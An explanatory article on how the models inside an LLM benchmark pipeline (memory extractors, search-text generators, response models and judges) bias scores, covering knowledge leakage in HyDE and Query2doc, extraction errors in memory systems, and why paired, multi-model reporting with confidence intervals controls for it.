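# How generator and extractor models bias LLM benchmark results, and how reporting across several models controls for it

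## The models inside a benchmark pipeline and why one score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. When a large language model (LLM) answers multiple-choice questions, the score depends almost entirely on the model and the questions. Many newer benchmarks instead test a method that needs language models to run, such as a way of storing old conversations or searching documents. One model writes or extracts text, another uses that text to answer a question, and often a third grades the answer. This chain of steps from test item to score is called a pipeline, and text that one step produces and a later step uses is called intermediate content.

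Researchers usually want to attribute a benchmark score to the method they are testing, but the score also depends on the models inside the pipeline. Changing those models can change the score, sometimes by enough to change which method scores highest. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the comparison with other models in the same roles.

### One question, step by step

Tests of conversational memory use nearly all of these models. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. In the shorter standard version, each history has about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) follows one of the questions through several pipelines: "What is the name of the playlist I created on Spotify?" The reference answer, "Summer Vibes", is somewhere in a history of about fifty chat sessions.

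An extractor turns those sessions into stored facts. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. For each new pair of messages, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini receives the pair, a summary of the whole conversation and the ten preceding messages, and outputs candidate facts. The same model then compares each candidate with the ten most similar facts already in the store and chooses whether to add a fact, update one, delete one or change nothing. So one model determines both which facts are stored and how they are worded. In an example from *Cognis* (Daftari, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a user called James writes that he got promoted to Senior Engineer. The extractor updates the entry on his job and adds a new one saying that he is excited about the role. That is probably true, but it isn't in the message, and a more literal extractor would have stored only the promotion.

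Next, a search step selects a few stored entries for the question. It usually uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The choice of embedding model can affect the score even though the model generates no text. When Wang replaced only the embedding model in a pipeline that searched the raw chats, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 53.4%.

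The response model, which papers also call the reader, the answer model or the QA backbone, receives the question and the selected entries and writes the answer. The judge then compares that answer with the reference. In Wang's set-up the judge, again GPT-4o-mini, gets only the reference and the candidate answer, and outputs yes or no. Chhikara and colleagues favor a model for this step because counting shared words can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is that Alice was born in March and the system answers that she was born in July, most of the words match but the answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues found more than 97% agreement between their judge, GPT-4o, and human experts.

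The only model a question-answering test needs is the response model. An evaluator can drop the extractor and store the chats word for word, which took no LLM calls in Wang's runs, while Mem0 took more than 1,000 per history. If the whole history fits into the prompt, the evaluator can also drop the search step, which gives the "full-context" baseline. If answers are short or multiple-choice, a matching rule can replace the judge, but the test then needs a different kind of extractor to pull the final answer out of the model's reply.

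Generators, which write new text for a later step, are also used in building tests and in search. For LongMemEval, Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote background stories for invented users and proposed the first questions and answers. Human experts found that these lacked depth and variety, and filtered and rewrote them. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) studies two search methods, HyDE and Query2doc, in which an LLM first writes a passage that answers the question, and the search engine then uses that passage to look for real documents. "Writing model" means whichever model produced the intermediate content, whether extractor or generator.

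Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, write the memory chain as nested functions. With E for extraction, U for updating the store, R for retrieval and A for answering, it comes to

$$\text{answer} = A\big(R(U(E(\text{chats})),\ \text{question}),\ \text{question}\big).$$

The final accuracy score measures only whether the system's answer matches the reference. In one example, a user named Barbara mentions her promotion to Senior Researcher, but the system later gives her title as Lead Research Scientist. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the extractor missed the promotion, the update step recorded it incorrectly, the search failed to find it, or the response model didn't use it.

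### Writing the score down

It helps to make a score's dependence on all this explicit:

$$S(\text{method},\ \text{writing model},\ \text{response model},\ \text{judge},\ \text{test items}).$$

A leaderboard prints one value of S. What a researcher normally wants is the method gain, the score of the new method minus the score of its baseline with the same models in every role. For a response model r, with everything else held fixed,

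$$D(r) = S(\text{new method},\ r) - S(\text{baseline},\ r).$$

Benchmark comparisons can easily fail to keep the same models in every role. Daftari and colleagues tested their Cognis memory system on LongMemEval with eight response models and a fixed judge. Accuracy ranged from 83.4% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 92.4% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Their headline comparison sets the 92.4% against 81.6% for a rival system, SuperMemory, a lead of 10.8 points. But SuperMemory's score was obtained with GPT-4.1 as the response model. With GPT-4.1, Cognis scores 87.2% and leads by 5.6 points, so nearly half of the headline gap came from a stronger response model.

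Most papers on memory systems hold the models fixed, though in different ways. *JustMem* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to build the memories, answer the questions and grade the answers for every method it compares. This is fair between methods, but it measures D for only one combination of models. It also allows a same-model advantage, meaning extra score when one model fills two roles, beyond its average effect in each. *AgentMemBench* (2026) likewise uses a single copy of one small model as response model and judge, and notes that this is a known source of leniency. *MemMA* (2026) partly separates the roles by varying the models that build and query the memory while keeping GPT-4o-mini as response model and judge.

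*GRAVITY* (2026) reports full results for two configurations. The first uses GPT-4o-mini for every role, and the second changes the extractor, the response model and the judge all at once. A gain that holds up under both is decent evidence for the method, but if the gain shrinks under the second, readers can't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

### Three things a model can do to a gain

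Suppose a lab tests a new memory method against a baseline under four response models. The numbers here are invented.

| Response model | Baseline | New method | Gain D(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Model 3 | 82 | 83 | +1 |
| Model 4 | 74 | 71 | −3 |

Going from Model 1 to Model 2 adds ten points to both scores, so the gain stays at 6. Changing the model leaves the comparison intact only when it shifts all scores equally, as it does here.

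Model 3 changes the size of the gain, plausibly because a strong response model may already find most answers in the baseline's text, which leaves a better method little to add. The new method still scores higher, but a reader deciding whether it is worth using needs to know whether the gain is six points or one.

With Model 4, the gain becomes a loss, which can happen when the new method passes along much more text and the response model performs poorly on long inputs. Such reversals also occur in real pipelines. When Wang replaced search results with the full chat history, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 14 points and Claude Sonnet lost 31. On the playlist question, for example, Sonnet answered correctly from the few passages that the search step had selected, but replied that it had no information about any playlists when it was given the whole history.

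A lab that tested only on Model 1 would accurately report +6, but that result would depend on the model as well as the method. Any part of a score difference that comes from the models rather than the method is a model-specific artefact.

The same reasoning applies to the other roles. Wang notes that a judge's bias cancels in a paired comparison as long as it is constant across the methods. For example, D doesn't change if the judge scores both methods four points too high. But if the judge overrates only long answers, it will bias D when one method produces longer answers.

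Three terms describe such artefacts. Hallucination is model output that contradicts the facts or the supplied text, or has no basis in them. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. High scores for its own text aren't enough to show self-preference, because the text may be good, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out. Knowledge leakage occurs when benchmark answers enter the pipeline from a model's training rather than from the supplied material.

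Hallucination and leakage often don't cancel when two methods are compared, because they affect only one of them. False facts from an extractor hurt a method that stores extracted facts, but not a baseline that stores the chats word for word. Leakage can help a method in which an LLM writes the search text, but it doesn't help the search step of a plain keyword baseline. If the same response model writes the answers for both methods, a judge's self-preference should raise both scores, so much of its effect should cancel in D(r), though it does not cancel in a ranking of response models.

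### How sure is a gain of six points?

So far the scores have stood as exact numbers, which they aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. For right-or-wrong grading, the typical size of that wobble, the standard error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{s(1-s)/n},$$

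where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If one drew new questions again and again and built the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For the baseline's 60% under Model 1, on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 56% to 64%.

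The difference between two scores includes the uncertainty in both. If we treat the 60% and the 66% as independent measurements, the interval around the 6-point gain runs from roughly 0 to 12 points, which is so wide that it is nearly useless.

The remedy is a paired comparison, which subtracts the two methods' scores question by question. This is possible because both methods answered the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the system under test, an effect of the question, and noise. Subtracting two systems' scores on the same question cancels out the question's difficulty. Suppose only the new method is right on 75 of the 500 questions, only the baseline is right on 45, and the two agree on the remaining 380. The net gain is 30 questions, or 6 points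 as before, but the standard error now comes from the per-question differences, and the interval narrows to about 1.7 to 10.3 points, which excludes zero.

That interval covers only the uncertainty from which questions were sampled. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and says evaluators must state which one they mean. Neither quantity accounts for a change of response model, so an interval of 1.7 to 10.3 under Model 1 is compatible with −3 under Model 4.

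A drop in the gain from +6 to +1 could be chance rather than an artefact, because each gain has its own error. If both have a standard error near 2.2 points and the errors are independent, the 5-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The 9-point difference between +6 and −3 is harder to explain by chance.

More models also mean more comparisons, and with enough comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes compared six similar models on 1,497 shared questions, which makes 15 pairs. Five pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of tests, and three still did afterwards. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not significant after such a correction.

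Evaluators comparing many methods often use a rank correlation to measure how far two rankings agree. Kendall's τ is the easiest to interpret. It is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the share of pairs in the wrong order as (1 − τ)/2. With four methods there are six pairs, so if a new response model reverses the order of one pair, τ is (5 − 1)/6, about 0.67. Spearman's ρ, the common alternative, is an ordinary correlation computed on the ranks.

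Rank correlation ignores the size of gains, so a gain can shrink from +6 to +1 while τ stays at 1. A τ of 0.67 is also not reassuring if the one pair that changes order is the new method and its baseline.

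## How generated search text can carry answers from training

Knowledge leakage is easy to overlook in search because the leaked answer doesn't have to appear in the final prompt. With HyDE and Query2doc, a generator writes a passage for the search engine, and that passage can contain the leaked answer.

These methods exist because queries are short and the documents that answer them often use different words. Someone who searches for "who killed nicholas ii of russia" needs a document about Bolsheviks and 1918. Neither word is in the query, but a generator can add both.

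### From query to search text

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. The generator receives the query q with an instruction to write a paragraph that answers it, and produces N passages, d₁ to d_N. HyDE then averages the embeddings (lists of numbers) that an embedding model f gives for the passages and the query:

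$$v = \frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(d_k) + f(q)\right].$$

The search engine returns the real documents whose embeddings are most similar to v. The response model receives only these documents, not the invented passages.

Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, kept the text itself. Their prompt shows the generator four examples and then asks for a passage d that answers the query. For keyword search, the new query is

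$$q^{+} = \text{concat}(q \times n,\ d),$$

which is the original query repeated n times, followed by the passage. They used n = 5, because a passage is much longer than a query and would otherwise swamp it. The expanded query goes to BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Gao and colleagues knew that the passages could contain false details, but assumed these would do little harm because an embedding has limited room and should keep a passage's general meaning while losing the specifics. Wang and colleagues doubted that an invented passage always means the same as the right document. Their method, Query2doc, has no comparable filter because every word of the passage reaches BM25, and they openly relied on what the generator had memorized. One of their sample passages, for the query "who sings monk theme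 song", dates the song's first use on the show to 2002 instead of 2003. It also names the singer, Randy Newman, which is what matches the right document. The wrong date did no harm there, mainly because the passage already contained the answer.

Invented details can still lead a search to the wrong documents. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which presents a system for searching astrophysics papers, compares HyDE with the plain query and keeps the rest of the search unchanged. For questions that need several papers, HyDE raised the share of relevant papers among the candidates from 92.0% to 94.3%. For questions about a single paper, it found no more candidates and ranked the right paper lower. The paper suggests this may be because plausible additions match passages in the wrong papers.

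HyDE's scores depend heavily on which model writes the passages. On a 2019 web-search test, Gao and colleagues measured nDCG@10, which runs here from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Their embedding model, Contriever, scored 44.5 without HyDE. With HyDE, it scored 48.9 when an 11-billion-parameter model wrote the passages, 53.8 with a 52-billion-parameter model and 61.3 with a version of GPT-3. A Contriever already trained on labeled searches scored 62.1 without HyDE. The two smaller generators lowered that score slightly, and only GPT-3 raised it. Larger models tend to write better and also know more, so this trend can't show whether the gains came from better search text or leaked answers.

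Gains also don't carry over from one search engine to another. Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) ran Query2doc with GPT-4.1 on the same 2019 test in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*. Without examples in the prompt, it raised BM25's score from 50.6 to 68.7. With BGE, an embedding model, the score rose only from 70.2 to 72.8, and with SPLADE, which already adds related words to a query, it fell from 73.1 to 70.0.

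### Does the passage already contain the evidence?

Yoon and colleagues tested for leakage on fact-checking, in which a system finds evidence for or against a claim and then gives a verdict. They used three datasets: FEVER (6,666 claims, with evidence from Wikipedia), SciFact (693 claims, with evidence from paper abstracts), and AVeriTeC (3,563 claims, with evidence from web documents). They generated the passages with seven models, from the small open model Mistral 7B to GPT-4o-mini, and repeated the generation eight times.

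The test for leaked evidence split each generated passage into sentences and dropped any that copied the claim almost word for word. GPT-4o-mini then compared each remaining sentence with each piece of gold evidence, the evidence human annotators had attached to the claim. A claim counted as matched if at least one sentence followed from the gold evidence. For a claim about US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's long fight with cancer, the gold evidence mentions colon cancer in 1999 and pancreatic cancer in 2009. The generated passage gave both, with the right years, before any search had taken place.

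The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6%, for HyDE with Gemini 1.5 Flash on SciFact, to 83.5%, for HyDE with GPT-4o-mini on FEVER. Two annotators also labeled passages for 500 AVeriTeC claims by hand and found similar shares. Switching Gemini from the HyDE prompt to the Query2doc prompt raised its share on SciFact from 27.6% to 50.8%. So the test measures what a generator wrote, which may be less than it learned in training.

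The searches found much more of the gold evidence for matched claims than for unmatched ones. Recall@5 is the share of the gold evidence that appears among the first five results. With GPT-4o-mini and HyDE on FEVER, Recall@5 was 40.0 on matched claims and 23.4 on unmatched ones. Contriever alone scored 26.8 on all claims. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the expansion methods helped consistently only when the generated passage contained sentences that followed from the gold evidence.

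A match doesn't prove that the generator remembered the evidence, though. Evidence that supports a true claim also supports a paraphrase of it, and the filter removed only near-verbatim copies, so a generator could score a match by restating the claim in new words. Yoon and colleagues stop short of claiming that leaked training data caused the passages.

### Are the matched claims just easier?

If a claim is about a famous person or event, a generator can probably write about it and any search engine can probably find evidence for it. If so, matched claims would score higher even without HyDE. Running the plain retriever separately on matched and unmatched claims would check this, but Yoon and colleagues report its score only for all claims together, in both the main results and the appendix.

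Some of the missing answer follows from arithmetic. Since 83.5% of the claims were matched, the plain retriever's 26.8 is a weighted average of its unknown scores on the two groups:

$$0.835\,b_{\text{matched}} + 0.165\,b_{\text{unmatched}} = 26.8.$$

If the plain retriever scored 26.8 on both matched and unmatched claims, HyDE gained 13.2 points on the matched claims and lost 3.4 on the unmatched ones. But if the unmatched claims are harder and the plain retriever scored only 15 on them, it must have scored about 29 on the matched claims. HyDE then gained about 11 points on matched claims and 8 on unmatched ones, which would be a much weaker case for leakage. Even if the plain retriever scored zero on the unmatched claims, it scored at most 32.1 on the matched ones, so HyDE must have added at least about 8 points there. The results therefore establish that HyDE gains on matched claims, but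 not that it fails without a match.

The other generators' results add to the doubt. On FEVER with HyDE, four of the seven scored above 26.8 even on their unmatched claims, and Llama 3.1 70B scored highest at 30.4. With Query2doc on the same dataset, however, all seven scored lower on unmatched claims than BM25 did overall.

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) ran the missing check on other datasets. They had the generator answer each question without documents, then sorted the questions by whether its answer was right. They report the plain search engine's score for both groups. The table gives their nDCG@10 results for BM25, with Llama 3 8B writing the Query2doc passages.

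| Dataset | Plain BM25, model doesn't know | Plain BM25, model knows | Query2doc gain, model doesn't know | Query2doc gain, model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.7 | 19.9 | +7.4 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA | 22.1 | 22.5 | +3.2 | +3.9 |
| MS MARCO | 27.2 | 20.1 | −1.1 | +4.0 |
| BioASQ | 57.4 | 39.7 | +1.6 | +1.1 |

Questions that the model could answer were mostly not easier for BM25, and on BioASQ, a biomedical set, they were much harder. This is evidence against easy questions explaining the whole pattern. A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, which may account for part of the difference on MS MARCO. But on TriviaQA with Contriever, the questions the model could answer had the higher starting score (39.5 against 35.5), and Query2doc still raised it by 0.3 while lowering the score on the other questions by 1.9.

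Knowledge from training clearly increases the gain on most of the datasets in the table, but it doesn't explain all of it. On Natural Questions, Query2doc added 7.4 points on questions the model had answered wrongly, compared with 9.4 on the others. Some of those 7.4 points may still come from training, since a model can get the answer wrong and still name the right person or place. The rest presumably comes from the generated passage using the vocabulary of a relevant document, as the methods intend.

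### Why seven generators could agree and still share a leak

In Yoon and colleagues' tests on FEVER and SciFact, all seven generators, from five developers, improved Recall@5 with both methods. On FEVER, HyDE raised it from 26.8 to between 35.0 and 40.4, depending on the generator. By the usual standard of cross-model reporting, this agreement is a strong result.

But all seven probably learned from Wikipedia, which is also where FEVER's evidence comes from. Write the gain with writing model w as

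$$D(w) = G + L(w),$$

where G is what the method would add without leakage and L(w) is what that model's leaked knowledge adds. Averaging over seven models gives G plus the average leak. More models make the average more precise, but they only remove the leak if it is positive for some models and negative for others, and there is no reason to expect that when all of them have read the same encyclopedia.

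Comparing models doesn't help much in estimating the size of the leak either. If leakage drove the whole gain, the generator with the most matches might be expected to gain the most. On FEVER with HyDE, Llama 3.1 70B gained the most with matches on 71.7% of claims, while GPT-4o-mini gained less despite matching on 83.5%.

Some researchers would object to the word "leak". *Revisiting Feedback Models for HyDE* (2025) describes the use of an LLM's knowledge as the core concept of the method. If users mostly ask about topics covered in the generator's training data, they benefit from that knowledge too, and the benchmark score is a fair forecast. The score is less reliable when a benchmark built on Wikipedia is used to predict performance on company files or last week's news. The second case matters more for fact-checkers, who often deal with new claims.

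### Controls that can expose a shared leak

An evaluator needs questions whose answers none of the generators could have learned. The evaluator can then compare the gain over the plain search engine on those questions with the gain on familiar ones. Comparing gains instead of raw scores matters because the new questions may be harder or easier for every method.

Recent events are the simplest source of questions that generators can't answer from training. The events have to postdate the training of every generator, and dates alone can mislead. *Priced Guidance* (2026), which tests whether models can propose future research, includes a recall audit of 849 papers. Claude Opus 5 described each paper's contents from its title alone, and a judge scored how well the description matched a summary, from 0 to 100. The monthly average fell from 87.9 for November 2025 to 52.6 for December, a plausible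 sign of where the model's training ended. The final test set leaves out every paper on which any generator scored 80 or more. This rule suits a cross-model comparison because a question that only one generator can answer from training still favors that generator. The cutoff removes obvious recall but perhaps not partial recall, and the questions stay clean only until newer models are trained on them.

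Private or invented facts stay out of training data longer. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote existing questions and their supporting documents with new names. A question about the singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band became one about the singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony". They kept the chain of reasoning and rejected a new question if a model answered it correctly without documents in any of three tries. Without documents, GPT-5 correctly answered 50% of their HotpotQA questions before the rewrite and 1.4% afterwards.

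The rewrite also widened the gaps between search systems. With GPT-5 as the response model, four systems scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original questions and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the new ones. There were only 74 questions, so each new score has a standard error of five or six points, and only the largest gaps are informative. GPT-5's accuracy when given the correct documents also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2%. This may be partly because memory no longer helped and partly because the questions became harder. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing a factual document with a fictitious one from the same template, which keeps the structure of the text and the logic of the question the same.

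Questions about invented facts would also directly test Gao and colleagues' original assumption. A generator can't have learned the singer of an invented band from its training data, so if HyDE still beats the plain retriever on such questions, the gain can't come from leaked answers.

The simplest control is to run the model on the questions without any documents and count the right answers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 82% without documents on QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the correct documents it got 99%, so even a perfect search system could show a gain of only 17 points. Lucky guesses inflate these figures. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports a no-document run with six models and separates yes/no and two-choice questions from those that require a name or number. Guessing alone would get about 3% of its whole test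 right.

For HyDE and Query2doc, the evaluator has to run this check on both the generator and the response model. A response model that didn't learn the answer in training can still benefit if the generator did and its text led the search to the right page.

Some common precautions are less effective than they appear. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) notes that the usual contamination checks search the training data for benchmark text, so they miss facts that a model learned from other pages. Instructing a model to ignore what it knows is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tested instructions to ignore knowledge from after a given date. Llama 3.3 70B behaved as if it lacked that knowledge on 68% of factual questions, but it chose the right answer for the earlier date on only 39% of questions that required causal reasoning. Hiding the names in a claim makes recall harder,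 but it also removes information that the model could legitimately use to check the claim. To separate lost recall from added difficulty, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compares how much the model's confidence changes on true claims and on false ones.

### When the response model reads the generated passage

HyDE and Query2doc use the generated passage only for search. Other pipelines also give it to the response model alongside the retrieved documents, so a false detail in the passage can go directly into the answer. An invented fact in a memory store can reach the answer the same way.

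*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) studied this with questions for which a generated passage and a retrieved passage led to different answers, only one of them right. The two passages were similar in length and appeared in random order. On Natural Questions, when GPT-4 had written the generated passage, it answered 91.3% of questions correctly if that passage led to the right answer, but only 17.7% if the retrieved passage did. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models also favored the generated passages.

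The preference for generated passages seems to come more from the text itself than from the answers the models give without a passage, since it remained on questions where that answer agreed with neither source. Generated passages resembled the question more closely, and they were complete, while the retrieved ones were fixed-length excerpts that could break off mid-thought. For Llama 2 13B, cutting the generated passages short reduced the preference by more than half on Natural Questions.

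Most of the models also favored their own passages over those of other models, which may indicate a same-model advantage. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which relied most on text from the larger Llama 2 model. Each pairing of generator and response model had its own set of conflicting questions, so some of the differences between pairings may come from the questions. All four models date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

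## How an extractor loses, changes or invents facts in memory

Unlike a search generator, which adds words to the query, a memory extractor mostly removes information. It reduces a long chat to a short list of facts, which is usually all the response model receives. *MemReader* (2026), which trains small models for this job, describes extraction as selective compression based on future usefulness. The extractor has to predict which details someone will ask about, and a wrong prediction lowers the memory method's score even if its search works perfectly.

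### What goes into the store

Memory systems differ in how much they change the original text. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) distinguishes systems that keep the raw text, systems in which a model writes free-form facts (such as Mem0's "User is vegetarian and dairy-free"), and systems that fill in a fixed schema of fields or relations (such as LIVES_IN and WORKS_AT).

An extractor's instructions partly determine what it keeps. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces a set written for Mem0. Under these instructions, each memory has to make sense on its own, name the person and give specific dates. The extractor should look for hobbies, career goals, family plans and "self-acceptance journeys", and should use only the user's messages. If the assistant recommends a restaurant and the user later asks which one it was, the store probably won't contain the answer.

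Such a list suits some benchmarks better than others. LoCoMo, a widely used set of ten long conversations, includes a question about when a speaker called Caroline joined an LGBTQ support group, and the list should cover that. The list much less clearly covers the name of a Spotify playlist, which is the answer to the LongMemEval question.

A memory system's method can also change while its name stays the same. According to *MemShift* (2026), the self-hosted version of Mem0 now only adds facts when it reads a chat, and updating or deleting them requires separate calls. Two results tables that both list "Mem0" may therefore describe different methods.

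### An omitted, an altered and an invented fact

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether a user can correct an earlier mistake after a memory system has compressed the conversation. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. A planted note gives the pens subtotal as $27 instead of $18, so the model concludes that the total is $55. The memory system stores only that conclusion, without the prices or quantities. When the user later points out that the pens subtotal is wrong, the response model lacks the figures it needs to recalculate the total.

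An altered fact is harder to spot than a missing one because the store still has an entry on the subject. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user says a new fascination with parrots made them reconsider their previous dislike, but the extractor stores "Dislikes parrots". Losing a single word can also change a fact. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks for type hints "everywhere" and a summary that records only a preference for type hints. In tests with planted instructions and facts of this kind, a memory built from summaries gave the exact answer 14% of the time, against 91% for one that kept the original wording.

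An extractor can invent a fact to reconcile an inconsistency in the chat. In a chat with a planted error, nine pens at $2 each cost $27, and Kwon found that Mem0's extractor had made up a pen count to fit. An extractor can also store false facts from the assistant's messages. Chen and colleagues describe a user whose friends are Linda and Joseph. The assistant mentions "Linda and Mark", and the extractor stores Mark.

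Errors add up when an entry has many fields. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) consider an extractor that fills in 20 fields and gets each right 97% of the time, provided the earlier ones are right. It produces a fully correct record only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of the time. The calculation is correct, though Petrov and colleagues have a commercial interest in the problem because they sell a memory system that checks and retries individual fields.

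### Why a later model can't recover what is missing

Petrov and colleagues express the limit with a standard inequality from information theory. Let X be the original chat, Z the memory written from it, and A the answer to a future question. Then

$$I(A;Z) \le I(A;X),$$

where I(A;Z) measures how much Z reveals about A. Compression can preserve everything relevant to a particular question, but it can't add anything. A response model may still guess the answer or know it from training, but then the answer doesn't come from the memory. An adds that extraction settles what is relevant before the question exists, whereas a system that stores the chat can decide after seeing the question.

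In Kwon's shopping problems, a memory of 300 characters had room for five purchases, and Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 all computed the right total in all 24 tries. With six purchases, one didn't fit, and all three models failed every time.

The same omission can appear in a benchmark as a refusal or as a confident error, depending on the response model and the output format. When the memory held only the wrong total, DeepSeek's chat model gave a wrong number in 86% of 96 cases, compared with 3% when the memory was empty. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 declined to answer in both conditions. But when the output format required a number, GPT-5.4 repeated the wrong total in 72% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 85%.

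### How often each stage fails

HaluMem, Chen and colleagues' benchmark, scores each stage separately against reference lists of the facts a system should store and update. The table gives results in percent for HaluMem's medium-length version, which has about 160,000 tokens of chat for each of 20 simulated users. GPT-4o wrote and graded all the answers.

| System | Reference facts stored | Accuracy of stored entries | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers right | Answers false | Answers missing |
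|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |

Zep has no function for listing everything it stored from a session, so its first two columns are empty. Of the other four systems, only MemOS stored more than half of the reference facts.

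The low scores in the accuracy column come mostly from extra entries, which matched no reference fact. Chen and colleagues interpret the scores as a high rate of hallucination, but entries that matched a reference fact were 86% to 92% accurate. Mem0 stored 16,291 entries, of which 10,556 matched a reference fact. By subtraction, the other 5,735 had an average accuracy of only about 14%.

Systems that store more facts also store more false information. HaluMem's chats contain false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. MemOS ignored 45% of these, while Memobase, which stored few of the reference facts, ignored 81%. In a longer version, with about a million tokens per user, MemOS stored 82% of the reference facts but ignored only 29% of the false details. Mem0, by contrast, stored just 3% of the reference facts in this version.

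Wrong updates appear rare, at about 1% or less of the updates each system should have made. Chen and colleagues point out that this is partly because so few facts reach the update stage, as a system can't update a fact it never stored. Of the updates they did make, Mem0 got about 2% wrong and Memobase nearly 10%.

MemOS, which stored the most reference facts, also answered the most questions correctly, and Memobase came last on both counts. GPT-4o answered for every system, so the response model can't explain these differences, though differences in search might. The final score is still a poor measure of what a system stored. On the longer version, Mem0 stored only 3% of the facts but answered 28% of the questions correctly. About 24% of the questions are about things the user never mentioned, and a system with a nearly empty memory can easily get those right by answering "I don't know".

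Most of the HaluMem team also worked on MemOS, the system that came out on top, so an independent run would be useful.

### Changing only the stored text

Comparisons between complete memory systems mix extraction errors with differences in search. An's experiment changed only the stored text and kept the search step, response model and judge the same. One store held short verbatim excerpts of the chat, and the other held facts that GPT-4o-mini had extracted, each with a type such as "decision" or "event". On 699 LoCoMo questions, the excerpts scored 43.9% and the extracted facts 28.0%. On LongMemEval, they scored 67.4% and 45.4%.

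One analysis could diagnose the failures on 58 LoCoMo questions that the response model answered correctly from the excerpts but not from the extracted facts. In 29% of them, the needed fact was missing from every stored entry. In another 40%, it appeared only in a field of surrounding context, not as a recorded fact. Lost content explains only part of the gap between excerpts and extracted facts. In one set of runs, storing the original text as single sentences instead of longer excerpts accounted for 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap.

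Stronger models didn't remove the gap, so a weak extractor probably doesn't explain it. With Claude models as both extractor and response model, the gap grew to 20.7 points, with the excerpts scoring 53.9% and the extracted facts 33.2%. Using a stronger extractor alone didn't close the gap either, though An tested that on only three of the ten conversations.

Extraction works better than storing excerpts under some conditions. When An wrote artificial conversations in which every fact fitted one of the extractor's types, the response model answered 81% of multi-step questions correctly with the extracted facts and about 25% with the excerpts. It also correctly refused more of LoCoMo's unanswerable questions with the extracted facts, 15.0% against 6.5%, apparently because there was less in the store to mislead it. With both facts and excerpts in the store, it scored 42.5% on the 699 answerable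 questions, not significantly different from its score with excerpts alone.

Omissions are a problem for a cross-model report because every response model that reads the store is missing the same facts. Testing ten response models on the same frozen memory would give ten scores, but all ten models would lack those facts.

### When a stronger writing model helps

The other option is to replace the model that writes the memories. Kwon did this for two off-the-shelf systems, LangChain's ConversationSummaryMemory, which keeps a running summary of the chat, and Mem0. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote memories from the same conversations, and Llama was the response model in both conditions. The scores are the share of 24 cases in which Llama reached the right answer after the user had pointed out the mistake.

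| Memory system and task | Llama 3.1 8B writes | Sonnet 4.6 writes |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain summary, arithmetic | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| LangChain summary, logic | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Mem0, arithmetic | 0.25 | 0.12 |
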